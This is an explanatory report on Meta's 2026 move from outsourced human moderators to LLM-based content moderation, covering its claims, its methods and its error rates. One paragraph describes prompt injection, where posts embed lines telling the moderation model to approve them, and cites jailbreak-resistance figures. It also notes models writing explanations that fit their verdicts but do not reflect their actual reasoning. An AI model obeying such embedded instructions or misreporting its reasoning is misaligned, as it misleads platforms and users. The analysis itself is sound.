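# Meta's 2026 plan to replace outsourced content moderators with in-house AI

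## What did Meta announce in March 2026, and how was its content reviewed before?

On 19 March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would use new AI systems for more of its content moderation and rely less on outside companies. Content moderation means deciding whether posts, ads and accounts break a platform's rules, and acting on those that do. Meta calls this content enforcement and publishes its rules as the Community Standards. Reviewers, or moderators, are people who make these decisions. Vendors are outside companies, such as the consultancy Accenture, that employ reviewers to do Meta's work under contract.

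In a short part of a longer post, Meta (2026) wrote that over "the next few years" it would deploy the AI systems across its apps "once we've seen them consistently perform better than our current methods" of enforcement. As it deployed them, it would rely less on vendors and strengthen its internal systems and workforce. Read literally, this means vendor work shrinks only as systems that have met that condition are deployed. Meta thought the technology suited repetitive review of graphic content, and areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would still review some content and have a role in the riskiest decisions, and the Community Standards would not change. In the same post, Meta launched an AI support assistant that answers questions about accounts and can carry out requests such as a password reset.

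Meta had set out much of this three months earlier. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), dated 11 December, the company described tests of large language models (LLMs), general AI models that can judge a post against a written rule. Meta wrote that it was finding these models more accurate than its existing systems. It expected to move to them over the next few years, with "less human review in areas that can be easily automated". The December report set no condition for the move and did not mention vendors. Meta added the condition and the consequence for vendors in March.

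### What Meta left open

Meta did not say how many jobs the plan would affect, name any vendors or give a timetable beyond "the next few years". It also did not say how it would decide whether a system is "better". That is probably the most important gap, because "better" can mean several things here.

Moderation can go wrong in two ways. A wrong removal (a false positive, or over-enforcement) is action against content or an account that broke no rule. A missed violation (a false negative) is content that breaks a rule and stays up. A system set to remove more will usually catch more violations but also take down more innocent posts. Meta reports precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct, and prevalence, the estimated share of content views that are views of violating content. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta put the precision of its removals at more than 90% on Facebook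 and more than 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. An AI system could exceed those precision figures while missing more violations, or the reverse, and Meta has not said which result would count as a pass. The early test results in the March post are of little help in judging this tradeoff because Meta reported each on a different measure.

In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the post, Meta said it was also using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this.

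Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how Meta tested earlier automated tools. The report is required by the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets duties for online platforms, including on complaints, automated decisions and reporting. Before launching a tool, Meta ran it on current posts without letting it act and logged what it would have done. Human reviewers then assessed the accuracy of those decisions. After launch, Meta tracked how many users appealed and how many won. If the new systems are tested the same way, they will be measured against human judgement, so it is hard to see how they could score better than people. To show that they did, someone more expert than the ordinary reviewers would have to judge both.

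Some press reports presented Meta's condition as something already achieved. Bloomberg's story, which also ran as The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026), said that according to Meta the new systems "consistently perform better than our current methods of content enforcement". It left out the preceding words in Meta's statement, "once we've seen them". The opening sentence, which is the same in Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), says Meta will cut back on vendors "soon", although The Star later gives the "few years" timeframe and notes that Meta named no vendors. *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*, from the market research firm EMARKETER, says Meta "is cutting back". *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors*, from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, is closer to Meta's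 announcement and describes plans to use such systems in the future.

In fairness to Bloomberg, Meta's own wording was unclear. In its integrity report of the same day, Meta wrote of the advanced systems "as we begin to deploy" them. Some may already have passed whatever test Meta applies, or the condition may cover only the wider rollout. Meta did not explain.

### One post's path through the earlier system

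Before Meta announced the plan, AI was already removing most of the content that the company took down. To see where human reviewers were involved, suppose someone posts a Facebook comment in German mocking a classmate by name.

Software checks the comment first. Rate limits catch accounts that act as fast as a bot. Matching tools compare the comment with text, links and images that Meta has already found to break its rules. Classifiers, an older kind of machine-learning system trained on labelled examples, then score how likely a post is to break one rule. Meta reported that, depending on the result, the AI typically takes no action, demotes the post so that fewer people see it, or removes it. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) explained that the company automated decisions in areas where content was "highly likely to be violating", which left reviewers free for cases that depend on context.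 People also step in when the technology misses something or needs more input, according to Meta's *How review teams work* (2024).

A mocking comment is hard for a classifier to judge because friends can use the same words as a joke. It may well go to a human reviewer, either because a classifier flagged it or because the classmate reported it. Flagged and reported items enter a review queue. According to Meta's account of how it prioritises content, software ranks them by severity, by how quickly users are sharing them and by how likely they are to break a rule. Reviewers therefore see a post about suicide, or a terrorist video that is spreading fast, before the insult.

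The reviewer who opens the comment most likely works for a vendor. Meta says the reviewer's screen has a standard layout for each type of content, a search function for the Community Standards and training materials, a slur highlighter that varies by region, and pop-up definitions of certain words. The reviewer decides whether the comment breaks the bullying rule and, if so, labels it with that rule.

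Meta reported that its technology improves by learning from thousands of human decisions, so the labels reviewers applied to posts also helped train the automated systems. Many vendor staff do this kind of work, called annotation, without moderating live posts. They label or write examples that developers use to train or test an AI system.

If Meta removes the comment, its author can appeal by asking Meta to review the decision. If the comment stays up, the classmate can ask for another review. People usually handled appeals, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by the Chinese technology news desk 凤凰网科技 in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). A user who loses may be able to take the case to the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to rule on the hardest questions about speech. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 312,166 complaints in the EU about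 removals for bullying and harassment and restored 54,020 posts in response, roughly one for every six complaints.

A user in the EU can also report the comment as illegal, rather than as a violation of Meta's rules. Meta handled these notices separately. It reported that people reviewed all of them except duplicates, and that the median time to action was 9.2 hours.

The share of decisions made by people depended heavily on which rule was being enforced. The figures below, calculated from Meta's data, cover posts and other unpaid content that Facebook removed in the EU between January and June 2025.

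| Rule | Items removed | Share removed by automation |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% |
| Restricted goods and services | 1,612,707 | 71% |
| Fraud and deception | 592,544 | 54% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% |
| Violent and graphic content | 26,177 | 44% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% |
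| All rules, including others | 23,800,120 | 81% |

Automation accounts for 81% of removals overall, but about two-thirds when spam is excluded. People still decided most of the cases of bullying and of threats, where meaning depends on who is speaking to whom. In March 2026, Meta picked out graphic content, scams and drugs (which come under restricted goods) for its new systems. These areas fall between spam and bullying in how much was automated, so they still involved a good deal of human work to replace. The table also understates what reviewers did, because it counts only removals and leaves out posts they examined and left up.

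### The vendors and their reviewers

Meta reported that it outsources moderation because partner companies let it cover time zones, languages and markets across the world. It added that its global scale lets it shift reviewers quickly when a crisis or a surge in demand hits one country. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relayed the Guardian's observation that Meta had also tried to save money by outsourcing moderation to teams in Kenya. Meta's long-time partner there was Sama, which critics have called a sweatshop because of how it paid and treated its staff. Both explanations can be true, because a company that needs reviewers in dozens of languages at all hours has good reason to hire them where wages are low.

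The Star's version of the March story named one vendor, Accenture. *Meta Expands AI Use For Content Moderation* (Suresh, 2026), a short item on the investor site Stocktwits, added Concentrix, an American outsourcing firm. Covalen employs reviewers for Meta in Ireland.

Meta supervised this workforce through its partner companies. *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers* (2019) describes weekly calls with these companies, regular visits, and monthly and quarterly reviews of their performance. According to Meta, the contracts also required them to meet standards on pay, benefits, working conditions and psychological support. In *Facts About Content Review on Facebook* (2018), a reply to a New York Times story, Meta denied that reviewers had quotas and said that their pay did not depend on how much they reviewed.

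Published counts of Meta's reviewers differ in whom they include. In July 2018 Meta had 7,500 reviewers, a mix of employees, contractors and partner companies' staff, according to Meta's *Hard Questions* (2018). By December of that year Meta put the number at about 15,000, out of some 30,000 people working on safety. In January 2022 Meta (2022) reported that its partners alone employed over 15,000 reviewers, at more than 20 sites and in over 50 languages. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* (2025) gives a figure of 40,000 moderators, which matches Meta's figure for everyone who works on safety and security, only some of whom are reviewers.

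More recent numbers come from the DSA reports, which cover only part of the workforce. In August 2025 Meta listed its reviewers for Facebook and Instagram by official EU language. Its figures add up to 7,932 people, of whom 5,199 worked in Spanish or Portuguese, 635 in German and one in Maltese. Meta had around another 4,600 reviewers worldwide for content that requires no language skills, such as nudity.

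Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its report on the first half of that year, according to the trade publication Social Media Today. The lower figure is the best recent count, but it is not a worldwide total. If Meta still counts reviewers as it did in 2025, the figure also excludes the roughly 4,600 who need no particular language and those who work in non-EU languages.

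The difference also does not directly measure job losses. According to *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study of such reports by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, some platforms count a reviewer who speaks three languages three times. Few companies disclose whether their reviewers work full time or a few hours a month. Meta's August 2025 table does not separate vendor staff from its own employees.

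### The changes of January 2025

The "current methods" that the new AI systems have to outperform were fairly new. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would narrow its automated detection. Meta had previously used what he called "filters that scanned for any policy violation". It would now focus them on illegal content and severe violations, such as those involving terrorism and drugs, and would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. Meta also loosened some rules on speech about immigrants, women and transgender people.

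Zuckerberg argued that the filters made too many mistakes. The newsletter Platformer harshly criticized the decision but agreed with him about the mistakes. Ten current and former employees told Platformer that the changes were likely to substantially increase harmful speech on the platforms.

This makes the user report more important for the comment about the classmate. Bullying is not among the severe categories that Meta names, so in principle the comment stays up until somebody reports it. In practice, automation still removed 199,250 items for bullying and harassment on Facebook in the EU over the next six months. But Digitalt Ansvar, a Danish organisation, found that Meta cut its moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, a drop that Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati attributes to the January changes.

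This complicates Meta's March 2026 promise. If a new system searched for the lesser violations again, it could find more of them than "current methods" do simply because Meta had stopped looking. That would benefit users who want such posts gone, but it would be weak evidence that the AI judges any individual post better than a reviewer does.

In the same announcement, Meta ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. This programme is easily confused with outsourced moderation because both are called "third-party". EMARKETER, for instance, presented the March plan as building on the earlier decision to use fewer third-party vendors for fact-checking. The fact-checkers were separate organisations that Meta paid to check the claims in viral posts. When they found a claim false, Meta showed the post to fewer people. Community Notes, a system in which volunteer users write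 the corrections, replaced them in the United States.

Fact-checkers continued working in Europe. Facebook demoted almost nine million items in the EU because of fact-checks in the first half of 2025, and when Meta reported on the second half, its advertising rules still referred to fact-checkers' ratings. Meta noted that such a demotion does not mean a post broke the Community Standards. Reviewers at Accenture, Covalen and the other vendors apply those standards, and the March 2026 plan concerns their work.

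## How does a language model review a post, and how does that differ from older systems?

### How a classifier works

A classifier learns from examples how to apply a rule. To build one for bullying, a company collects thousands of posts that people have labelled as bullying or harmless. Training software adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until its output matches those labels as closely as possible. The classifier then gives each new post a score for how likely it is to break the bullying rule. That score covers only bullying, so detecting nudity or drug sales requires separate training examples.

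At Meta, one model made a prediction about a post and a separate system decided what to do with it, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). In the simplest arrangement, the second system removes posts with a prediction score above a fixed threshold and leaves the rest alone.

A traditional classifier does not use the written rule directly, and has to infer it from what the posts labelled as violations have in common, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. If Meta changes its definition of bullying, the classifier keeps applying the old one until people label posts under the new definition and engineers retrain it. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Spotify, points out that relabelling the old examples is often impractical.

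Classifiers also perform poorly when abuse takes a new form, even if the rule it breaks stays the same. Meta's *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content* (2021) gives the example of posts that used the phrase "DNA changer" to put people off vaccines. Few labelled posts contained the phrase, so a classifier trained in the usual way might have missed the others. Meta was then using the Few-Shot Learner, built to work from a small number of examples, to address this problem.

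Small differences in wording also caused problems. In 2022 Meta showed two nearly identical images of a health headline, one misleading and the other made accurate by changing two words. Software that is too aggressive removes both, while software that is too cautious misses a simple screenshot of the misleading one.

These older systems did much more than filter words. Meta's *ML Applications* describes models that already analyzed text and images together, and one that improved hate speech classifiers in several languages. The main difference with an LLM is that it receives the rule itself as text.

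### How an LLM judges the same post

Palla and colleagues call this approach "policy as prompt", where a prompt is the text that someone gives a model to work from. Meta has not published the design of the system it is deploying. The closest public description is a paper by its own researchers, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments on three moderation tasks that use data from Meta's products. The paper shows how such a system can operate, though it may differ from what Meta now runs.

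In the format that Liu and colleagues used, the prompt for the German comment that mocks a classmate would contain an instruction ("imagine you are reviewing for" a given task), the comment, and the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The rules follow as numbered steps. For bullying, one step might be to check whether the comment names a private person, and another to check whether it degrades that person. The model writes out its reasoning step by step, then gives a true-or-false answer for each rule and a final verdict. Software also records the probability that the model assigned to the verdict, which serves the same purpose as the classifier's score.

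The context in the prompt matters a lot here. The model can take into account earlier comments in which the two classmates trade insults and laugh about it only if the prompt includes them. Otherwise it has to judge the insult without that context, as would a reviewer who saw only the comment.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, works on the same principle. It takes a written policy and a piece of content, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. The developer can rewrite the policy and apply the new version at once, without retraining the model. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could write a rule for posts about cheating. The company recommends this approach when harms are changing quickly, the subject is too nuanced for small classifiers, or a developer has too few examples to train one.

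LLMs still need human judgement in training. OpenAI trained an internal tool of this kind, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it when its answers matched those of human experts. Liu and colleagues used the same general method, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Their models, trained on a few hundred examples, often matched or beat models conventionally trained on tens of thousands of labelled posts. An LLM may therefore need far fewer labels, but each label has more influence on what it learns.

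Classifiers are still useful alongside LLMs. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the LLM is slow and costly to run on everything a platform carries. For some subjects, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers and passes only the content they flag as potentially relevant to Safety Reasoner. Even so, this kind of checking used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its product launches.

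A platform the size of Facebook has an even stronger reason to use LLMs selectively. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company had begun using LLMs to take posts out of the review queue when it was highly confident that the posts broke no rule. This saves reviewers' time, but if the model is wrong, a violation stays up without a reviewer seeing it.

The written reason is more useful than a bare score because staff can read it and a user could in principle contest it. But it does not always reflect how the model reached its verdict, so a user could read a fluent explanation and still not know why the post was removed. When Liu and colleagues rewarded models only for correct verdicts, the explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, and the models increasingly produced reasons to fit the answer. Adding rewards for the length and quality of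 the reasoning improved the results. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) also warns that the models' reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy they were asked to apply.

### What is known about Meta's own system

Meta has described how it tests the new systems in more detail than how they work. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a companion page to the March announcement, the company compares each system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before letting it act. A system that matched those reviewers could outperform ordinary ones. Each model must also meet accuracy benchmarks, which Meta has not published, and the company continues to monitor it after launch.

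Meta reported in May 2025 that it had trained LLMs on the Community Standards. The Financial Times later reported that the models also learned from past human decisions. heise online's summary of that story, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), specifies that these included reviewers' decisions on appeals. Appeals are useful for training because someone has looked at the post again, but they aren't a fair sample of what people post because they cover only decisions that users contested.

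The Financial Times also reported that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, according to heise online and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Muse Spark is the first in a series from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division. An updated version, Muse Spark 1.1, came out on 9 July 2026. *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes it as a multimodal reasoning model, meaning it can work with images as well as text. Meta's two March pages on the new systems don't name the underlying model, so the evidence for the switch is the Financial Times's reporting.

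Two models given the same rule and the same post can reach different verdicts, so a result obtained with Gemini may not hold for Muse Spark. Meta would have to rerun its tests after the switch, and outsiders cannot tell which model produced the results announced in March.

There is also a case for the change, because Meta controls all the instructions given to its own model, including the moderation rules. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) points out that an LLM ranks instructions from the company that built it above those from that company's customers.

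### The account takeover and the fake shop

In March, Meta gave two examples of what the new systems can do. In one, the AI prevented an account takeover after it detected that someone had logged in from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Meta said each change on its own would look harmless to a person reviewing the account.

The three signs are much more informative together than alone. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that one login in 10,000 is a takeover and that each sign is 20 times as common in takeovers as in ordinary use. One sign alone raises the probability of a takeover to about 0.2%, far too low to justify locking anyone out. If the signs are independent, all three together raise it to about 44%. In practice, a traveller who gets a security warning may well change the password, so the signs are not fully independent and the true figure would be lower.

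This example is weak evidence about LLMs in particular. Meta did not specify what kind of model caught the takeover, and older machine-learning systems can combine signals in the same way. Meta also compared the AI with a person, not with its earlier software.

The other example is a better fit for a general model. A website posing as a popular sporting goods store displayed the store's real logo, but had unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. A tool that only recognises logos would not flag the site, because the logo was genuine. Noticing that the prices and address didn't match the logo takes some general knowledge of shops and brands. Meta reported that in broader testing this AI cut views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%, but it did not report how many honest discount shops the system flagged.

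### Languages

Meta also claims that the new systems can handle the languages of 98% of internet users, compared with about 80 languages before. The size of the improvement is unclear because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a number of languages. Eighty well-chosen languages could already cover most internet users. The older figure seems to describe Meta's human workforce, since Meta's *Detecting violations* states that its reviewers work in more than 80 languages.

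A model can also cover a language without judging posts in it well. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on exam questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger version scored 85% in Spanish, 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba. OpenAI cautions that this measured the model as a chatbot, not as a moderator. Still, a model that understands Yoruba less well is probably also worse at spotting a veiled threat in it. Neumann and colleagues list weaker results outside English among the reasons platforms had not widely left such models to work on their own. Harrison Dupré relayed that Meta employees had made a similar complaint to the Guardian about the live systems.

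LLM review should be compared, though, with the review that speakers of these languages had before. An LLM with mediocre Maltese might still be better than relying on Meta's one Maltese reviewer to clear the queue. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, lists better moderation in "low-resource" languages, those with little training text, as one of the plan's possible benefits. It also warns that AI still has trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language. Meta could settle much of this by publishing its error rates for each language.

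### Where to set the threshold

Whether the probability comes from a classifier or an LLM, someone has to decide how high it must be before a post comes down. Call the probability of a violation p. If Meta removes the post, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a wrong removal. If Meta leaves the post up, the expected cost is p × the cost of a missed violation. Removal has the lower expected cost when:

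p > cost of wrong removal / (cost of wrong removal + cost of missed violation)

Liu and colleagues describe setting thresholds to meet targets of this kind, but Meta has not published how much harm it assigns to each type of mistake. The following numbers are invented. If missing a scam does four times as much harm as wrongly removing an honest ad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. Meta should then remove any ad with more than a 20% chance of being a scam, even though an ad just above that threshold is probably honest. If wrongly removing a political post is nine times as bad as missing a violation, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9.

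Human review is a third option. Suppose it costs 0.4 on the same scale and the reviewer is always right. Review is then better than leaving the post up when p is above 0.4 / (cost of missed violation), and better than automatic removal when p is below 1 − 0.4 / (cost of wrong removal).

| | Suspected scam | Political post |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong removal | 1 | 9 |
| Cost of a missed violation | 4 | 1 |
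| Threshold with no human review | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Leave up | below 0.10 | below 0.40 |
| Send to a reviewer | 0.10 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.96 |
| Remove automatically | above 0.60 | above 0.96 |

With these values, the system automatically removes an ad that scores 0.7 as a scam but sends a political post with the same score to a person. Real reviewers make mistakes, which makes review less useful and narrows the range of scores sent to a person.

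The band also narrows if reviewers become scarce or expensive. In this example, it disappears once the cost of review reaches 0.8 for scams or 0.9 for political posts, and the model then decides every case, including the least certain ones. A better model also reduces human review, because it correctly gives more posts a score near 0 or 1 and fewer fall in the middle. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from a falling share of human decisions alone whether the AI has improved.

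Meta has changed its thresholds before. In the January 2025 announcement, quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*, Zuckerberg said that the filters would need "much higher confidence" before removing anything, and acknowledged that Meta would catch less. Meta later reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, partly by raising thresholds and requiring more than one layer of review in some cases. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise to more sharing of it and to its efforts to reduce mistakes.

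All of this assumes that p is a true probability, so that about seven in ten posts that score 0.7 break the rule. LLMs that reason before answering tend not to produce such scores. Liu and colleagues found that the model's written reasoning had usually determined the answer before the model gave it, so the scores bunched near 0 and 1. A threshold cannot separate doubtful cases from clear ones if both get these extreme scores, and few posts would reach the middle band.

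The researchers partly corrected this. Running the model several times on the same post and averaging the scores helped a little, but going beyond about four runs brought no further gain. On one task, they had the model give a first answer, check specific facts, such as whether the post contained a link, and then answer again. At a setting where 90% of flagged posts were real violations, the share of violations that the model caught rose from 5% to 59%. Performance can therefore depend heavily on engineering details such as how the model is questioned, and Meta has not disclosed these for its live system.

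### Weaknesses of the method

A model trained on human decisions also learns the mistakes in them. Reviewers disagree with one another, and their standards change over time. At the end of 2025, Meta's estimate of the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to changes in reviewers' training and workflow, which affected how they labelled the sample. A model trained on the earlier labels would have learned the earlier standard, and it would look accurate if Meta tested it against labels from the same period.

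Scale makes any such error worse. If a reviewer misunderstands a slang word, the mistake affects one queue, and colleagues may judge similar posts correctly, but a model can make the same mistake everywhere at once. Software faults spread in a similar way. Meta disclosed that a bug briefly more than doubled wrong removals in the last quarter of 2025. However, engineers can correct a single model much faster than a company can retrain thousands of people.

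Some errors may come from the general model on which the moderation system is built. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that leading models, including ones from Google and Meta, were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. The Board tested what the models wrote, not how they moderated, but a model with that tendency might also judge posts about those governments differently. Meta's plan to use AI in measuring prevalence could make such a bias harder to detect, because any posts missed by both the enforcement system and the measurement system would not appear in the figures.

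The wording of a rule can change decisions even when its meaning stays the same. Palla and colleagues tested this on requests that users had typed into a music platform's playlist tool, drawn from a set of 2,115 texts that moderators had labelled. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the same policy in several styles. Rules organized into sections and bullet points gave the highest accuracy, and long-winded rules gave the lowest. Altering the punctuation and shortening the policy gave almost equal overall accuracy, at 78.9% and 79.0%, but the two versions led to different decisions on some of the same texts. Average accuracy hides these differences, though a user whose post was removed because of a rule's punctuation would have good reason to complain. Larger and newer models may be less sensitive to wording, but Meta would still need to test each edit to a rule before using it, which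 would take away some of the speed that makes the method attractive.

Users can also write posts aimed at the model. In a prompt injection, the post contains text meant to work as an instruction, such as a line telling the model to approve it. A human reviewer would just find such a line odd. Scammers already keep changing their tactics, and they have an obvious motive to try this on moderation systems. When OpenAI tested the gpt-oss-safeguard models as chatbots, with user messages that tried to make them break their instructions, the larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%.

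The remaining weakness comes from the plan itself, which shrinks the supply of new human labels as AI takes over reviewers' decisions. Meta's earlier systems learned from those everyday decisions, a feedback loop that Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) calls "vital to keeping our systems current". The AI's own decisions are a poor substitute because training on them would reinforce its existing mistakes. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from Australia's RMIT University, notes that companies are cutting annotators as well as moderators.

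Old labels become less useful as slang, scams and political insults change. Neumann and colleagues argue that an LLM's judgements rest on past language, while moderation depends on how people use words now. Aswad and colleagues ask for regular audits of real performance and for retraining that involves people. Those audits would have to include posts the AI left up. If reviewers see only appeals and borderline scores, they will miss violations that the model confidently classified as acceptable.

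Meta does plan to keep some of this expertise by strengthening a specialised in-house team that applies its rules. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that a few hundred very good labels can help a lot, but such labels are slow to produce. In the process they describe, policy staff label the first few hundred examples. Expert reviewers take about two months to train, and they then produce a few hundred labels a week, many of which need several rounds of correction. If a team working at that rate had to cover 80 languages, each language would get only a handful of new labels a week.

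## Do the AI systems make better decisions than human reviewers?

Meta says its AI systems make slightly better decisions than human reviewers. In November 2026 the company told the Guardian that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, and found 10% more violations. Meta has not published the tests, so outsiders have to judge the claim from a few headline results, the company's regular reports and a small amount of research on other models.

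Meta's claims have become broader over time. In May 2025 it wrote that it was beginning to see LLMs "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas", as quoted by the American public radio station WYSU (2025). In December it described one test in which new LLMs beat both its automated systems and its reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonated celebrities. In March 2026 it gave results for several areas, and by June it gave an overall average.

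### The March results

Meta published four numerical results without the totals needed to calculate an error rate from any of them.

| Result | Compared with | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 scam attempts a day found and stopped | Review teams, which had caught none of them | Total attempts; attempts that people caught and the AI missed; false alarms |
| Twice as much violating adult sexual solicitation found, with over 60% fewer mistakes | Review teams | Number of posts reviewed; both mistake rates; violations that both missed |
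| User reports of the most impersonated celebrities down by over 80% | Apparently, reports before the system | Number of reports; genuine, fan or parody accounts removed |
| Views of ads with scams and other serious violations down by 7% | Apparently, views without the system | Number of views; honest ads blocked |

Meta's figure of 5,000 scam attempts a day counts only those that the AI caught and people missed. Any second reviewer, human or machine, would find some cases like that, because two reviewers rarely miss exactly the same ones. To show that the AI is better, Meta would also have to publish the number of scams that people caught and the AI missed. The 5,000 is also small by Meta's standards, since the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, or about 436,000 a day. This is only a rough comparison, because the 5,000 were attempts to trick people into giving away their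 login details, while the larger figure counts ads.

The solicitation result is more impressive because it covers both missed violations and wrong removals. Suppose human reviewers made 900 correct removals and 100 wrong ones. An AI that found twice as many violations would make 1,800 correct removals. If 4% of its removals were mistakes, instead of 10%, about 75 would be wrong, so wrong removals would fall even though total removals nearly doubled. This assumes that Meta counts mistakes as a share of removals, which it did not specify.

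The earlier system was also weak on sexual solicitation. In the first half of 2025, users in the EU filed 100,417 appeals against removals for sexual solicitation and sexually explicit language, and Meta restored 57,963 posts (Meta, *Transparency Report for Facebook*, 2025). That is about 58%, compared with 35% across all rules and 12% for hateful conduct. These percentages are approximate because some restored posts relate to appeals from an earlier period. A new system therefore had a lot of room to improve on solicitation, and improvement there is weak evidence about how it would handle hateful conduct.

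The impersonation figure counts user reports, so it depends on what people notice and choose to report. Meta also chose the most impersonated celebrities, which may exaggerate the system's effect, because a wave of fake accounts often subsides after its peak whatever the platform does. An 80% fall is probably too large to be explained by this alone. The figure also leaves out ordinary people whose photos scammers use, and Meta can't find those fake accounts by looking for a famous face.

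The fake-shop detector's 7% reduction in ad views is the smallest of the four numbers and probably the closest to what users experience, because it measures what people saw rather than what a system caught.

### Why the average gain is so much smaller

The Decoder and heise online took the 13% and 10% figures from a Financial Times report in June. Meta gave the same figures in its November statement, quoted by Harrison Dupré, and attributed them to "the latest tests". Meta was either repeating the old averages or had obtained identical ones after five more months of testing.

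A company announcing a new technology naturally picks its best results, so some gap between 60% and 13% is unsurprising. The average also includes rules on which the AI gains little. If the areas with 60% fewer mistakes accounted for a tenth of all the mistakes people made, the AI would need to make only about 8% fewer mistakes on everything else to reach 13% overall. If those areas accounted for a quarter of the mistakes, the AI would have to be slightly worse than people on the rest. Either is possible, because Meta has not given results for each rule or explained how it weights them.

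Early trials can also overstate a system's performance because engineers choose a narrow problem, adjust the prompt and threshold until the results look good, and test on posts similar to those they used for tuning. Performance usually drops when the system is used on a wider range of material.

Meta reports both fewer mistakes and more violations found, which moving a threshold alone could not have achieved. If the numbers are right, the systems are on average better at telling violations from innocent posts, even if only slightly.

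A lower mistake rate does not guarantee fewer mistakes in total, though, because the AI may act more often. If people make 100 mistakes in every 1,000 actions, an AI with a 13% lower rate would make 87. If it acted three times as often, it would make 261. If it acted only about 15% more often, about as many users would wrongly lose a post as under human review.

Such an increase is plausible, because Meta says the systems "can increase capacity in any language based on need", and there were too few people to look at everything. It is not necessarily bad. In the example, correct removals also rise, from 900 to 2,739. The overall result might be better for a platform full of scams, but not for one where people argue about politics. But the systems could make "13% fewer mistakes" per 1,000 actions and still remove innocent posts from many more people.

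### "Less than 0.1%"

In its report on the third quarter of 2025, Meta wrote that less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram had been "removed incorrectly". This is a share of everything people posted, including the more than 99% that Meta left alone, and not an error rate for removals. A system that removed one post in 1,000 and was wrong every time would produce almost the same figure.

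Meta also said that about one in ten removals was a mistake, which is the more useful error rate. This is consistent with the 0.1% figure because Meta removed less than 1% of all content, and a tenth of 1% is 0.1%.

Meta said there were "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content in the quarter. As upper limits, 0.1% would be 200 million out of 200 billion pieces, or 500 million out of 500 billion. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* gives Meta's actual counts as more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Together that is about 53 million in three months, or more than half a million a day.

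These numbers are a baseline for the new systems. If 10% of human reviewers' removals are wrong and the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes, 8.7% of its removals are still wrong. A user whose photo is removed would be only slightly less likely than before to have lost it by mistake.

### Has precision improved?

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision, the share of removals that were correct, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Precision on Facebook has barely changed since the third quarter of 2025. On Instagram, the share of removals that were wrong fell from just under 13% to about 8%, which is a large improvement if Meta measured both periods in the same way.

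It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the AI. Meta had been reducing mistakes since January 2025 by narrowing its automated detection. Seven months before the March announcement, its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction in the United States at more than 75%. A company can reduce mistakes simply by removing fewer posts. To isolate the effect of the LLMs, Meta would need to compare their decisions with human decisions on similar posts in the same months.

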